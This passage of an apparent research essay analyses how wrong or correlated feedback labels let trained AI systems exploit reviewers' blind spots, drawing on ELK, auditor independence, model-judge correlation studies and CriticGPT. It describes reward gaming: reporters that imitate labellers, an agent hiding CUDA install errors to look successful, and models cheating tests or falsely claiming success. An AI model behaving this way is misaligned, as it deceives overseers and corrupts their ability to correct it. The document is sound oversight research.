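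Description length gives a rough idea of the effect. After five further audits, the quality-tracking policy would need about 14,500 bits to list its 2,055 exceptions, down from 23,200. The audits have removed 45% of the errors but only 38% of the bits. If the 55 errors above the floor follow no pattern, the pipeline-modelling policy must list them too, which takes about 700 bits. It still produces the shorter file if its rule for the floor adds less than about 13,800 bits, or some 1,700 characters.

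Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that, for a sufficiently powerful system, the best way to predict labels will always involve modelling the person who gives them. The example suggests a weaker conclusion. A policy gains nothing from modelling reviewers who are right, and it gains little from modelling them when the errors they share are few or hard to describe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews entries to a contest on getting AI systems to report what they know. The organisers think the third claim extends beyond a simulator of an unaided person. Their human simulator imitates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next, and so on. They allow that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might give the right answer to every question, but they say that showing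 this would take a new argument.

Some contestants proposed using the chain of overseers' judgements as training data. Let $H(1)$ be the judgements of a hurried rater, $H(2)$ those of an auditor with an hour to spare, and so on, with later overseers eventually reaching the truth. A developer could train a model on $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hope that it extrapolates to judgements better than any in the data. The Alignment Research Center replies that the model might instead learn $H(M)$, the judgements of a later overseer who is better than the last auditor in the data but can still be fooled.

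Labelling each judgement with its overseer's number doesn't fix this. A model could learn to predict what overseer $n$ would say for any $n$ that occurs in the data. But if asked about overseer one million, it might treat the number as a typo, because the process that produced its training data could never have produced that label.

### Better labellers, and the reporters that still fit their labels

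Everything so far has concerned wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues consider labels with no errors as they try several ways to train an honest reporter for the AI that guards a diamond in a vault. They represent a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of linked facts with probabilities attached. When people know different things, each person labels the cases they understand, so the network represents everyone's combined knowledge.

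In the basic method, someone watches the video and labels only simple cases, and the human simulator, a reporter that imitates the watcher, fits every label. In the first improvement, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the watcher, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits the 9th, while the watcher checks the 12th, 17th and 90th and finds nothing wrong. The human simulator then gives a wrong answer and is penalized.

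Another bad reporter escapes the penalty by using everything people know to draw the best conclusions it can from the video, like a watcher who checks all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor, the part of the AI that forecasts the video, has missed it too, and in those cases the honest reporter would also be wrong. The two reporters therefore perform equally well on the training data. They differ only if the AI later tampers with the camera in a way that depends on something people don't know, such as an obscure property of transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory.

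The second improvement is to teach people more. AI assistants run experiments, explain the results and help the operator use them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. Even so, explaining something may take far more compute than learning to predict it. For example, a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts only the protein's shape. They want a method that needs little more compute than ordinary training, so the predictor may have learned facts that the assistants can't teach within that limit. A reporter that reasons well from everything the assistants can teach would fit every label but miss any tampering that depends on the remaining facts.

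In the third, known as imitative generalisation, people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. A computer searches for changes to their understanding and keeps those that improve their forecasts of the video. This should close the gap between what the predictor has learned and what people can feasibly learn. But the best model might not include familiar things like diamonds and robbers. People could then use it to predict the camera's picture without knowing how to label whether the diamond was safe.

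| Source of the labels | Bad reporter that fits all of them | Tampering it would not report |
|---|---|---|
| A person watching the video | Answers as the watcher would | Anything that fools the watcher |
| The person operating the vault | Reasons as well as possible from what people know | Anything that depends on facts people don't know |
| People taught by AI assistants | Reasons as well as possible from what the assistants can teach | Anything that depends on facts too costly to teach |
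| People given the best learnable model | As in the row above, if people can't interpret the model | Anything they can't express in familiar concepts |

In every row, the bad reporter matches the honest one on the training data and goes wrong only in cases that none of the labellers can judge. Perfect cleaning therefore wouldn't settle which of them training produces. The same is true of preference labels. If every label about medicines were right, the labels would fit both a quality-tracking policy and a policy that gave whatever answer well-informed pharmacists would accept. The two would differ only on questions that those pharmacists get wrong, and someone else would have to supply the correct labels for those questions. Removing the last surviving error takes away the pipeline-modelling policy's advantage, but both policies then fit the labels equally well, and the training method's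 inductive bias determines which one training produces.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to influence that bias. Penalising complex reporters would fail in the hard case described earlier, where translating the predictor's concepts is more complicated than imitating a person. They are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a carefully designed dataset might contain problems that honest translation solves much faster than imitation does.

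The series shows only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues abandon a strategy as soon as they find one plausible story in which it goes wrong, however unlikely. They think it plausible that even the basic method would produce an honest reporter, and Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at about 50%. The contest that followed drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes, mainly for ideas that overcame every counterexample it had published. It then published new counterexamples to the winning approaches, though some required extra pessimistic assumptions.

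If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters on different data and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter flagged tampering. This makes the task easier because only one reporter has to detect each problem.

### Auditing a policy that keeps changing

The floor calculation assumes that auditors repeatedly check the same 100,000 comparisons. In practice, developers train a policy on the cleaned labels and have people judge its new answers. These answers contain a different mix of mistakes, because training has already discouraged the ones that reviewers catch.

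In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI systems that do safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study how to make the next generation of agents safe, and people approve the results. They argue that training agents on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

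Suppose a policy gives wrong answers to 10% of prompts, and auditors would miss 38% of those wrong answers, as in the correlated audit. Suppose also that retraining removes nine-tenths of the errors that auditors catch and none of those they miss. The policy would then give wrong answers to only 4.4% of prompts, but auditors would miss 86% of them, even though the auditors are no less skilled than before.

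This calculation assumes that training does not change how often the missed errors occur. If wrong answers that reviewers accept also earn higher scores than correct ones, as the two-hour answer about paracetamol does, training will make them more common. Something like this happened in the experiment described earlier, in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement. They report that models already make many mistakes on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But they also say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures don't show that training has concentrated errors where reviewers are weakest.

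Their other reasons for expecting trouble apply to human feedback more generally. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Errors in different pieces of work may also be correlated, because agents share training data and reviewers share biases. Ten papers that rest on the same mistaken assumption provide much less reassurance than ten independent ones, and reviewers who don't know about the shared assumption will be overconfident.

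Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and then a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but argue that it may come too late in safety research on very powerful AI, because approving a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

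For more ordinary errors, a changing policy may help the auditors. One bad label about dosing intervals is easy to miss among 100,000, but a policy that gives the same bad advice in thousands of conversations will probably give it to a few pharmacists, and some of them may complain. How much this helps depends on whether the harm is visible and whether anyone traces it to the advice.

### When the regress can stop

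On a fixed set of comparisons, wrong labels stop favouring the pipeline-modelling policy in two situations. In the first, there are no errors that every audit would miss, so enough auditing removes them all. In the second, some errors survive, but too few to keep training from reaching the quality-tracking policy. Neither situation requires anyone to certify the last reviewer.

In the earlier description-length example, the margin was about 1,300 wrong labels in 100,000, for a pipeline-modelling policy that takes 10,000 more bits to describe. A floor of 1,000 would be low enough. Three further audits would leave about 1,350 wrong labels, still above the margin, and a fourth would leave about 1,170, which is below it. With a floor of 2,000, no number of audits by the same pool of people would be enough, so the developer would have to lower the floor or widen the margin.

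When the policy keeps changing, the condition has to hold in every round, and a floor low enough for the first policy's answers may be too high for the fifth policy's. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better human review is enough for the hardest judgements. They expect carefully chosen judges, better review tools and structured discussion among experts to all run into the limits of human judgement.

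### Training on labels that may be wrong

Christiano and colleagues propose four ways to make a small amount of error harmless. One is to penalise only answers that a reviewer is sure are wrong. The developer generates an alternative to each answer and penalises the original only if it is unambiguously worse.

This rule could remove part of a blind spot. Reviewers may mildly prefer the brisk two-hour answer to the correct one, and that preference would no longer count. But confident mistakes would remain. On questions like those in the experiment on reliance, where participants were more confident when the model's answer was wrong, ignoring unsure reviewers could even discard mostly good labels.

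Another proposal is to have an AI critic point out how the reviewer might be mistaken. This directly targets the errors that make up the floor, because a good caveat can turn a confident mistake into a doubt, and a doubtful reviewer imposes no penalty. A groundless caveat only loses a usable label. Christiano and colleagues therefore accept a critic that makes reviewers unsure most of the time, as long as enough confident judgements remain. They also think the critic's job is fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe.

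But the critic has to be selective. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 labels are wrong, and the critic makes reviewers doubt 90% of the correct labels but only half of the wrong ones, because reviewers dismiss warnings that conflict with their firm beliefs. That leaves 9,800 correct labels and 1,000 wrong ones, and the error rate rises from 2% to about 9%. The method lowers the error rate only if the critic makes reviewers doubt a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. The critic must also be honest. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make people unsure about anything. They hope to prevent this with techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

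Another of the four proposals is to discard or recheck the most influential labels. This requires a few test cases on which the honest reporter and the human simulator would disagree. The developer then uses a mathematical approximation called an influence function to estimate, for each training example, how much the model's answers to those cases would change if that example were left out of training.

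This could expose a handful of stray errors but probably not a large group of similar ones, such as those on the floor. If 2,000 labels all favour brisk dosing advice, removing any one of them changes very little, because the model learns the same thing from the other 1,999. Removing all of them would change a great deal, so a developer might do better to measure the influence of whole groups of similar labels. But groups of correct labels also have a large influence, so someone would still have to decide which groups were wrong, and everyone available has the same blind spot. The proposal seems sound for the case Christiano and colleagues have in mind, where only a very small fraction of the data supports the bad reporter.

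Their remaining suggestion is to learn from fewer examples. People make many mistakes when they judge millions of answers in a hurry. A developer could instead take 10,000 comparisons, give reviewers as much time as they want, and have each comparison checked ten times. That takes as many judgements as auditing the full 100,000 once, though each would cost more. The developer would then hope that the reward model generalises from this small, clean set.

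Much depends on how the developer chooses the 10,000. A random tenth of the worked example would contain about 200 errors from the floor, and repeated checking by the same pool of people wouldn't find them. The smaller number still helps, because the quality-tracking policy would need only about 1,400 bits to list those errors. The pipeline-modelling policy would have the shorter file only if its description of the blind spot added fewer than about 180 characters. That might be enough to say that reviewers never check dosing intervals, but hardly enough to list many misconceptions. But Christiano and colleagues warn that an honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the reporter is complicated compared with the predictor.

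The developer could instead pick only comparisons whose answers are beyond doubt. The set might then contain no errors, but it would also contain none of the questions that people find hard. This is the basic method from the vault, which labels only cases simple enough to be sure about. The pipeline-modelling and quality-tracking policies would fit such a set equally well, and the method's success would depend on how the trained model generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

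## Whether auditors independent of the raters end the regress

Repeated audits cannot remove errors that every available auditor makes, so developers can look for auditors elsewhere by hiring a second labelling firm, recruiting a separate panel or using another company's model. These auditors are independent in the everyday sense, but they reduce the remaining errors only if they make different mistakes than the existing auditors do.

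### Independence of organisation and independence of error

An auditor has organisational independence if neither the raters nor the developer controls the auditor's pay or findings. An auditor has independence of error, in the statistical sense, if the auditor is no more likely to be wrong on the comparisons that raters got wrong than on the others. A second labelling firm might give the same instructions to people with the same schooling, who would know as little about dosing intervals as the first firm's raters. A pharmacist on the developer's own staff would spot the two-hour answer immediately.

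Organisational independence solves a separate problem, that of auditors not reporting the errors they notice. An employee whose manager wants the dataset finished may keep quiet. An outside auditor may report more of the errors they notice, but isn't necessarily better at finding them.

A developer can accidentally favor auditors who tend to make the same mistakes as the raters. In the worked example, two auditors were equally accurate, but the one whose mistakes were correlated with the raters' agreed with them more often than the one whose mistakes were independent. A developer who chose the auditor who agreed more often with the existing labels would end up with the one who shares the raters' blind spot.

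### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and a voting step selects the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the separately written versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from a single specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. If every version had failed on one input in 10,000, independently of the others, we would expect two versions to fail together only three or four times in the whole experiment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of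 faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The engineer Jack Ganssle, who quotes their conclusion, notes that it came with many caveats. The experiment covered a single programming problem. Knight and Leveson answered criticism from supporters of the method in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The later analysis by Brilliant and colleagues suggests that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

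Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even when the programmers work separately. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their main idea is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

The same mathematics applies to labelling. Let $d_R(x)$ be the chance that a rater gets comparison $x$ wrong, and $d_A(x)$ the chance that an auditor does. If the two judge separately, then

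$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \bar d_R\,\bar d_A + \mathrm{Cov}(d_R, d_A)$$

where the bars mean averages over all comparisons. The covariance is positive when the comparisons that are hard for raters are also hard for auditors. If auditors come from the same pool as raters, $d_R$ and $d_A$ are identical, and the covariance is simply the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so such auditors never share fewer errors with the raters than independence predicts, and they share more whenever difficulty varies.

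*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs built by deliberately different methods. Different methods can have trouble with different inputs, so the covariance can be negative. When it is, two reviewers share fewer errors than independent ones would.

In the next table, raters get 64% of 10,000 hard comparisons wrong and 4% of the other 90,000, which keeps their overall error rate at 10%. Each of the three auditors has an overall error rate of 5%.

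| What the auditor finds hard | Errors on the raters' hard comparisons | Errors on the rest | Errors shared with the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same comparisons | 32% | 2% | 2,120 |
| Nothing in particular | 5% | 5% | 500 |
| Mostly other comparisons | 1% | 5.4% | 260 |

The auditor in the first row shares more than four times as many errors with the raters as it would if their errors were independent. This can happen even if the auditor and raters have no employer or teacher in common. To get closer to the last row, a developer could use a program that extracts every dose from an answer and looks it up in a medicines database. The answer's confident tone would not affect the program, and the gaps in its database need not match the gaps in raters' knowledge. But the program would check only what its author had thought to include.

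### How many independent auditors a panel is worth

If the available auditors make correlated mistakes, hiring more of them brings diminishing returns. A formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent auditors that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the panel and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' mistakes. The formula follows from the variance of the share of the panel that is wrong on a given comparison. If each member errs with probability $p$, that variance is $p(1-p)/n$ when mistakes are independent, and correlation multiplies it by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. The effective number is the size of a panel with independent mistakes that has the same variance.

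| Auditors | Worth at a correlation of 0.1 | Worth at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones.

Language models come close to that figure when they judge preference comparisons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test set that specifies the better answer in each pair. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.44, which makes the nine worth 1.99 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 95.5% of the time. If the models had made mistakes independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would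 have been right 99.5% of the time.

Kohli also tested the models on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On these, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, and giving more accurate models more weight in the vote hardly helped.

Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either. On one of the inference sets, the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Mixing companies helped somewhat more on RewardBench, where models from the same family were noticeably more correlated than models from different families.

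When all nine models gave the same answer on that inference set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Auditors leave these cases alone because nobody disputes the answers. The 9.1% figure may overstate the problem, since Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and some of the questions are ambiguous.

Panels of people seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent judges on the inference questions. But the simulated panels drew their labels from the same people whose majority defined the correct answer. Any mistake most of them made counted as correct, so the estimate can't show whether people share a blind spot.

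### Mistakes with a common cause

Reliability engineers measure dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also makes its backup fail. In the worked example, the shared blind spot accounts for 3,680 of the raters' 10,000 errors (37%) and 3,680 of the auditor's 5,000 (74%).

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the idea to audits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

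The grade for shared components comes closest to independence of error. The last column below gives the chance that one auditor catches a fault the audited system missed, assuming that each misses 10% of all faults.

| Grade | Relation between auditor and audited system | Assumed common-cause share | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, tools and hosting | 90% | 9.9% |
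| 1 | Different version of the model, some shared tools or hosting | 70% | 29.0% |
| 2 | Different model family, supplier and tools | 46% | 50.9% |
| 3 | No shared learned component | 5% | 85.9% |

The researchers combine these figures with assumptions about how often auditors report what they find, and estimate how each audit performs on the type of fault it handles worst. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of those faults, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with unrelated models and protected records. Under these assumptions, using different components improves an audit much more than hiring an outside firm.

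But Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that they measured none of this. They chose the 90% and 70% themselves, calculated the 46% from Kohli's panel, and took the 5% from the top of the range in an engineering standard for diverse electronic systems. If different models remained as correlated as Kohli's even at grade 3, the internal team's 51.6% would fall to 30.6%. The ranking of the two audits seems more secure than the percentages.

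The grades are also hard to apply to human feedback. A human auditor shares no software with an AI system, so a check by a person would earn the top grade for components. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that people and models may still find the same cases difficult, which a list of components can't show. If the auditors and raters were both human, there would be no components to compare.

The correlation between pairs of auditors also doesn't determine whether there is a share of faults that repeated audits would never catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for a correlation of 0.44 between reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. In one, there are some faults that no reviewer can catch. In the other, difficulty varies smoothly and each reviewer has some chance of catching every fault. They credit this comparison to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

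| Reviewers | Missed by all, if some faults defeat everyone | Missed by all, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The two explanations give the same result for two reviewers and differ only when there are three or more. Nine reviewers whose votes are worth only two independent votes may therefore still catch far more than two reviewers would, if a single objection is enough to trigger a correct decision.

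Kohli's counts allow a rough check of whether the models share a fixed blind spot. On the inference set where the models erred about a third of the time, with an average correlation of 0.39, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of questions and all nine were right on 29%. With the same averages, a fixed blind spot would predict about 16% and 12%, while smoothly varying difficulty would predict about 5% and 29%. The shared mistakes on that task therefore seem to reflect a range of difficulty more than a fixed set of questions that no model could answer. If so, adding reviewers would keep uncovering errors, but more and more slowly. However, this is only one task, its correct answers are debatable, and the result doesn't rule out a floor of errors in preference labels that additional reviewers would never find.

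### Whether better models make more varied mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

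Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't work for preference labels, because a comparison has only one wrong answer and two judges who are both wrong must agree on it. The relevant measure for preferences is how often both judges are wrong on the same comparison.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes. A model that audits labels from a related model could miss errors for the same reason.

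Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means they agree completely. In the worked example, where each judgement is a definite choice, the correlated auditor agrees with the raters on 92.54% of labels, and accuracy alone would produce 86% agreement. The similarity is therefore $(0.9254 - 0.86)/(1 - 0.86)$, or about 0.47.

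The researchers then asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

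Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared errors doesn't have to rise, but it can. In the worked example, an auditor who errs 5% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 shares about 2,130 errors with the raters, while one who errs 3% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 shares about 2,860.

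Correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But forecasters with equally good information will also be wrong together when something unlikely happens, so these figures don't directly measure shared misconceptions.

### People and models on the same cases

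Human raters with a model as auditor may be a better combination. People get tired and remember recent cases too vividly, while models invent facts and can change their answers when the same information comes in a different order. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this argument about doctors and language models. It cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 medical case descriptions, in which people's errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other.

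Different causes can still produce errors on the same cases. Models learn from medical texts that people wrote, so they may pick up doctors' mistaken rules of thumb. Amoei and colleagues also cite a breast-cancer screening study in which tumours that were difficult for radiologists were difficult for AI too.

They propose that each hospital test a model before using it. Doctors would diagnose a set of cases without help, the model would diagnose the same cases, and the hospital would compare both with a reliable reference diagnosis. Each case would then fall into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. A developer could do the same with raters and an auditor.

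Amoei and colleagues haven't run such a test, and know of no published one that compares unaided doctors with a language model on a hospital's own cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half as many. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, a correlation that small can double the number an audit misses.

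It also takes many cases to show that errors are independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should reject a model if the errors it shares with the doctor exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and collect more data if the estimate is too uncertain to tell. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the doctor's would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

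Independence can also disappear once reviewers see each other's work. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model listed all of a doctor's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. In another trial they cite, even doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a model gave them incorrect advice. An auditor is therefore more likely to remain independent if they judge each comparison before seeing the rater's label.

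### Reviewers who see the same incomplete record

Even reviewers with nothing else in common can make the same mistake if they see the same incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what an AI system learns from RLHF when evaluators see only part of what it did.

In one of their cases, an AI agent has to install a graphics card driver and then CUDA, software that uses the card. The evaluator sees only a log of the results. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally so that any error appears in the log, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails with its errors hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried to install it.

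The evaluator has to guess what a silent log means. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation scores 10 points, no attempt scores 0, a visible failure scores −5 and a hidden failure scores −9. If the evaluator thinks that one silent log in ten comes from a hidden failure, it will estimate the average loss from a silent log at only 0.9 points. The table shows the average scores when half of all installations fail.

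| Agent's choice | Value as the evaluator sees it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | −0.9 | 0 |
| Install it and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install it and hide errors | 4.55 | 0.5 |

Training on this evaluator's preferences would teach the agent to hide errors. An auditor from another company who read the same log with similar expectations would agree with the evaluator, so nobody would dispute the label. An auditor who thought that more than about 56% of silent logs concealed a failure would prefer visible errors, but would also mark down an agent that had skipped CUDA, because the log looks the same in both cases. Having more people read the log would not add information about what the agent did.

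Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where what happened completely determines what the evaluator sees. They compare a policy that only looks best to the evaluator with a truly best policy that looks worse. The first policy must make the evaluator overestimate its results more than the second does, for example by hiding errors, or sacrifice results to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail, or both.

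They also gave the training method an exact account of what a simulated evaluator could see and believed. The method then found the best behaviour in three of four test settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth, several sets of values would have produced identical feedback, so even unlimited feedback could not have identified the right one.

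Protecting the record from tampering doesn't help if the record is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that verifies web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the recorded data ended exactly at the size limit of the company's reading tool. Such a record can be authentic but contain no information about the rest of the page.

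This limit matters most when an AI system has information that its reviewers can't see. In the paracetamol example, anyone with a reliable reference book could check the dangerous advice, which is visible in the answer. In the CUDA example, an auditor who tried to run the software would discover every hidden failure. Checking different evidence removes this kind of shared error, even if the auditor works in the same team as the raters.

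### How much independence is enough

If a third party settles every dispute correctly, about $500 + 6{,}540\rho$ errors survive in the worked example, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the raters' and auditor's mistakes. In the earlier description-length example, the margin of error was about 1,300 wrong labels. To stay within that margin after one audit, the developer would need an auditor whose mistakes have a correlation below about 0.12 with the raters'.

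The average correlation of 0.44 that Kohli found between models would leave nearly 3,400 errors. That correlation is most relevant when one model labels the data and another audits it. The correlation between human raters and a model auditor may well be lower, but a developer would have to measure it on the kind of comparison in question.

An auditor whose mistakes are independent of the raters' removes most errors that come from the raters' misconceptions. A second auditor would catch nearly all of the 500 or so errors that the first misses by coincidence, but only if the second auditor's mistakes were also independent of the first's. If the two auditors' mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, about 260 errors would remain. A developer therefore needs auditors who differ from one another as well as from the raters to end the regress.

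None of this helps if the auditor's label always replaces the rater's, because every mistake the auditor makes then ends up in the final labels, whether or not the raters shared it. The pipeline-modelling policy then only has to predict the auditor, and the only way to reduce surviving errors is to find an auditor who makes fewer mistakes.

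## Whether auditors stronger than the raters end the regress

Time, expertise, AI assistance and access to outcomes can all make an auditor more accurate than the raters. In the paracetamol example, someone with an hour to spare could read the leaflet in the packet, and a pharmacist wouldn't need to. A language model could point out the two-hour interval to an auditor who would otherwise skip over it. A developer could also wait to see what happened to people who followed the advice. But these advantages may not make the auditor more accurate on the comparisons where raters do worst.

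### More accurate overall, but wrong in the same places

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the worked example depend on a detail few people know, such as a dosing interval. The table compares two auditors, assuming that raters and auditors err independently within each group of comparisons.

| | Wrong on the 2,000 | Wrong on the other 98,000 | Wrong overall | Errors shared with the raters |
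|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90% | 8.4% | 10% | – |
| More accurate auditor | 80% | 0.4% | 2% | 1,470 |
| Less accurate auditor | 5% | 5% | 5% | 500 |

The more accurate auditor makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the other, but it shares almost three times as many with the raters, and nearly all of these shared mistakes are among the 2,000. The less accurate auditor therefore leaves cleaner data if a third party settles disputes correctly. But if the auditor's label always replaces the rater's, the more accurate auditor does better, leaving 2,000 wrong labels rather than 5,000.

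An auditor's error rate also depends on which answers the auditor judges. Training on these labels would reward brisk advice about intervals, so the policy would probably give more of it. If such comparisons rose from 2% to 10% of the total, the more accurate auditor's error rate would rise from 2% to about 8.4% with no loss of skill. An auditor therefore has to be good at judging whatever the policy can produce, not just better than the raters, and the policy may improve faster than the auditor does. The better-taught labellers in the diamond-vault example had this problem because they knew more than the original labellers but less than the AI's predictor.

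### What model critics catch and invent

CriticGPT, a critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI, is an early test of AI assistance. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so that the critic would have known errors to find. The researchers asked them to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained the critic on these rankings, much as chat models are trained on ordinary preference labels.

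For comparison, contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data reviewed the code themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per example, and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

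Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. But contractors had written the inserted bugs, and raters had already caught the natural ones, so neither set could contain an error that everyone in the pool would miss.

A test on answers that a rater had called flawless comes closer to measuring surviving errors. When the critic reported a problem in one of these answers, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they found such a problem in 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers. It still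 suggests that a critic finds many errors that a second human check would miss.

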